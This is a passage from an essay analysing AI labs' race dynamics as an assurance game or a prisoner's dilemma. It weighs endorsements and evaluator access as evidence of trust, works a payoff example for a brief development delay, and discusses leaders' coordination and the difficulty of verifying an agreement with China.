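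The endorsements are weak evidence of whether the leaders face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a leader who planned to race while others slowed down would have posted the same words. In the Manchester experiment, such promises often failed when players had a motive to mislead.

Letting evaluators in is better evidence, because a lab that hopes to cheat has reason to keep outsiders away from its training runs. Anthropic offered this before anyone else agreed to it, as we would expect from a player in an assurance game who wants to be trusted. The redactions and the abandoned check on computing power weaken this evidence.

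In the assurance game, a short delay like Anthropic's requires as much trust as a full slowdown. Suppose a brief delay has one-eighth of the effects of a full slowdown. If both labs race, each still gets 2. If both delay, each gets 2.25. A lab that delays alone gets 1.75, and one that races while its rival delays gets 2.125. If *p* is the chance that the rival delays, delaying yields an average of 1.75 + 0.5*p* and racing yields 2 + 0.125*p*. Delaying is therefore better only if *p* is above 2/3, the same threshold as for a full slowdown.

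The difference is that a lab that wrongly trusts its rival loses a quarter of a point instead of two points, and it learns how the rival responds. A leader who is only 50% sure of a rival might risk that loss to find out, then decide whether to try something larger. This only works if the rival knows about the delay. In 2022 Anthropic held back its chatbot without telling anyone, and OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT. This time Anthropic announced its delay at least a month before it ended.

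The contest over leadership has become less visible. Musk, Altman and Hassabis each endorsed a competitor's plan, Hassabis two months after publishing his own. But pacing leaves each lab in charge of its own project, so none of them had to accept the less attractive option of joining someone else's.

Even if the four labs trusted one another completely, Amodei's plan would let them slow down only until Chinese labs caught up with American ones. Slowing down for longer would require an agreement with the Chinese government, and Amodei expects compliance to be hard to verify. Berkowitz also saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts.
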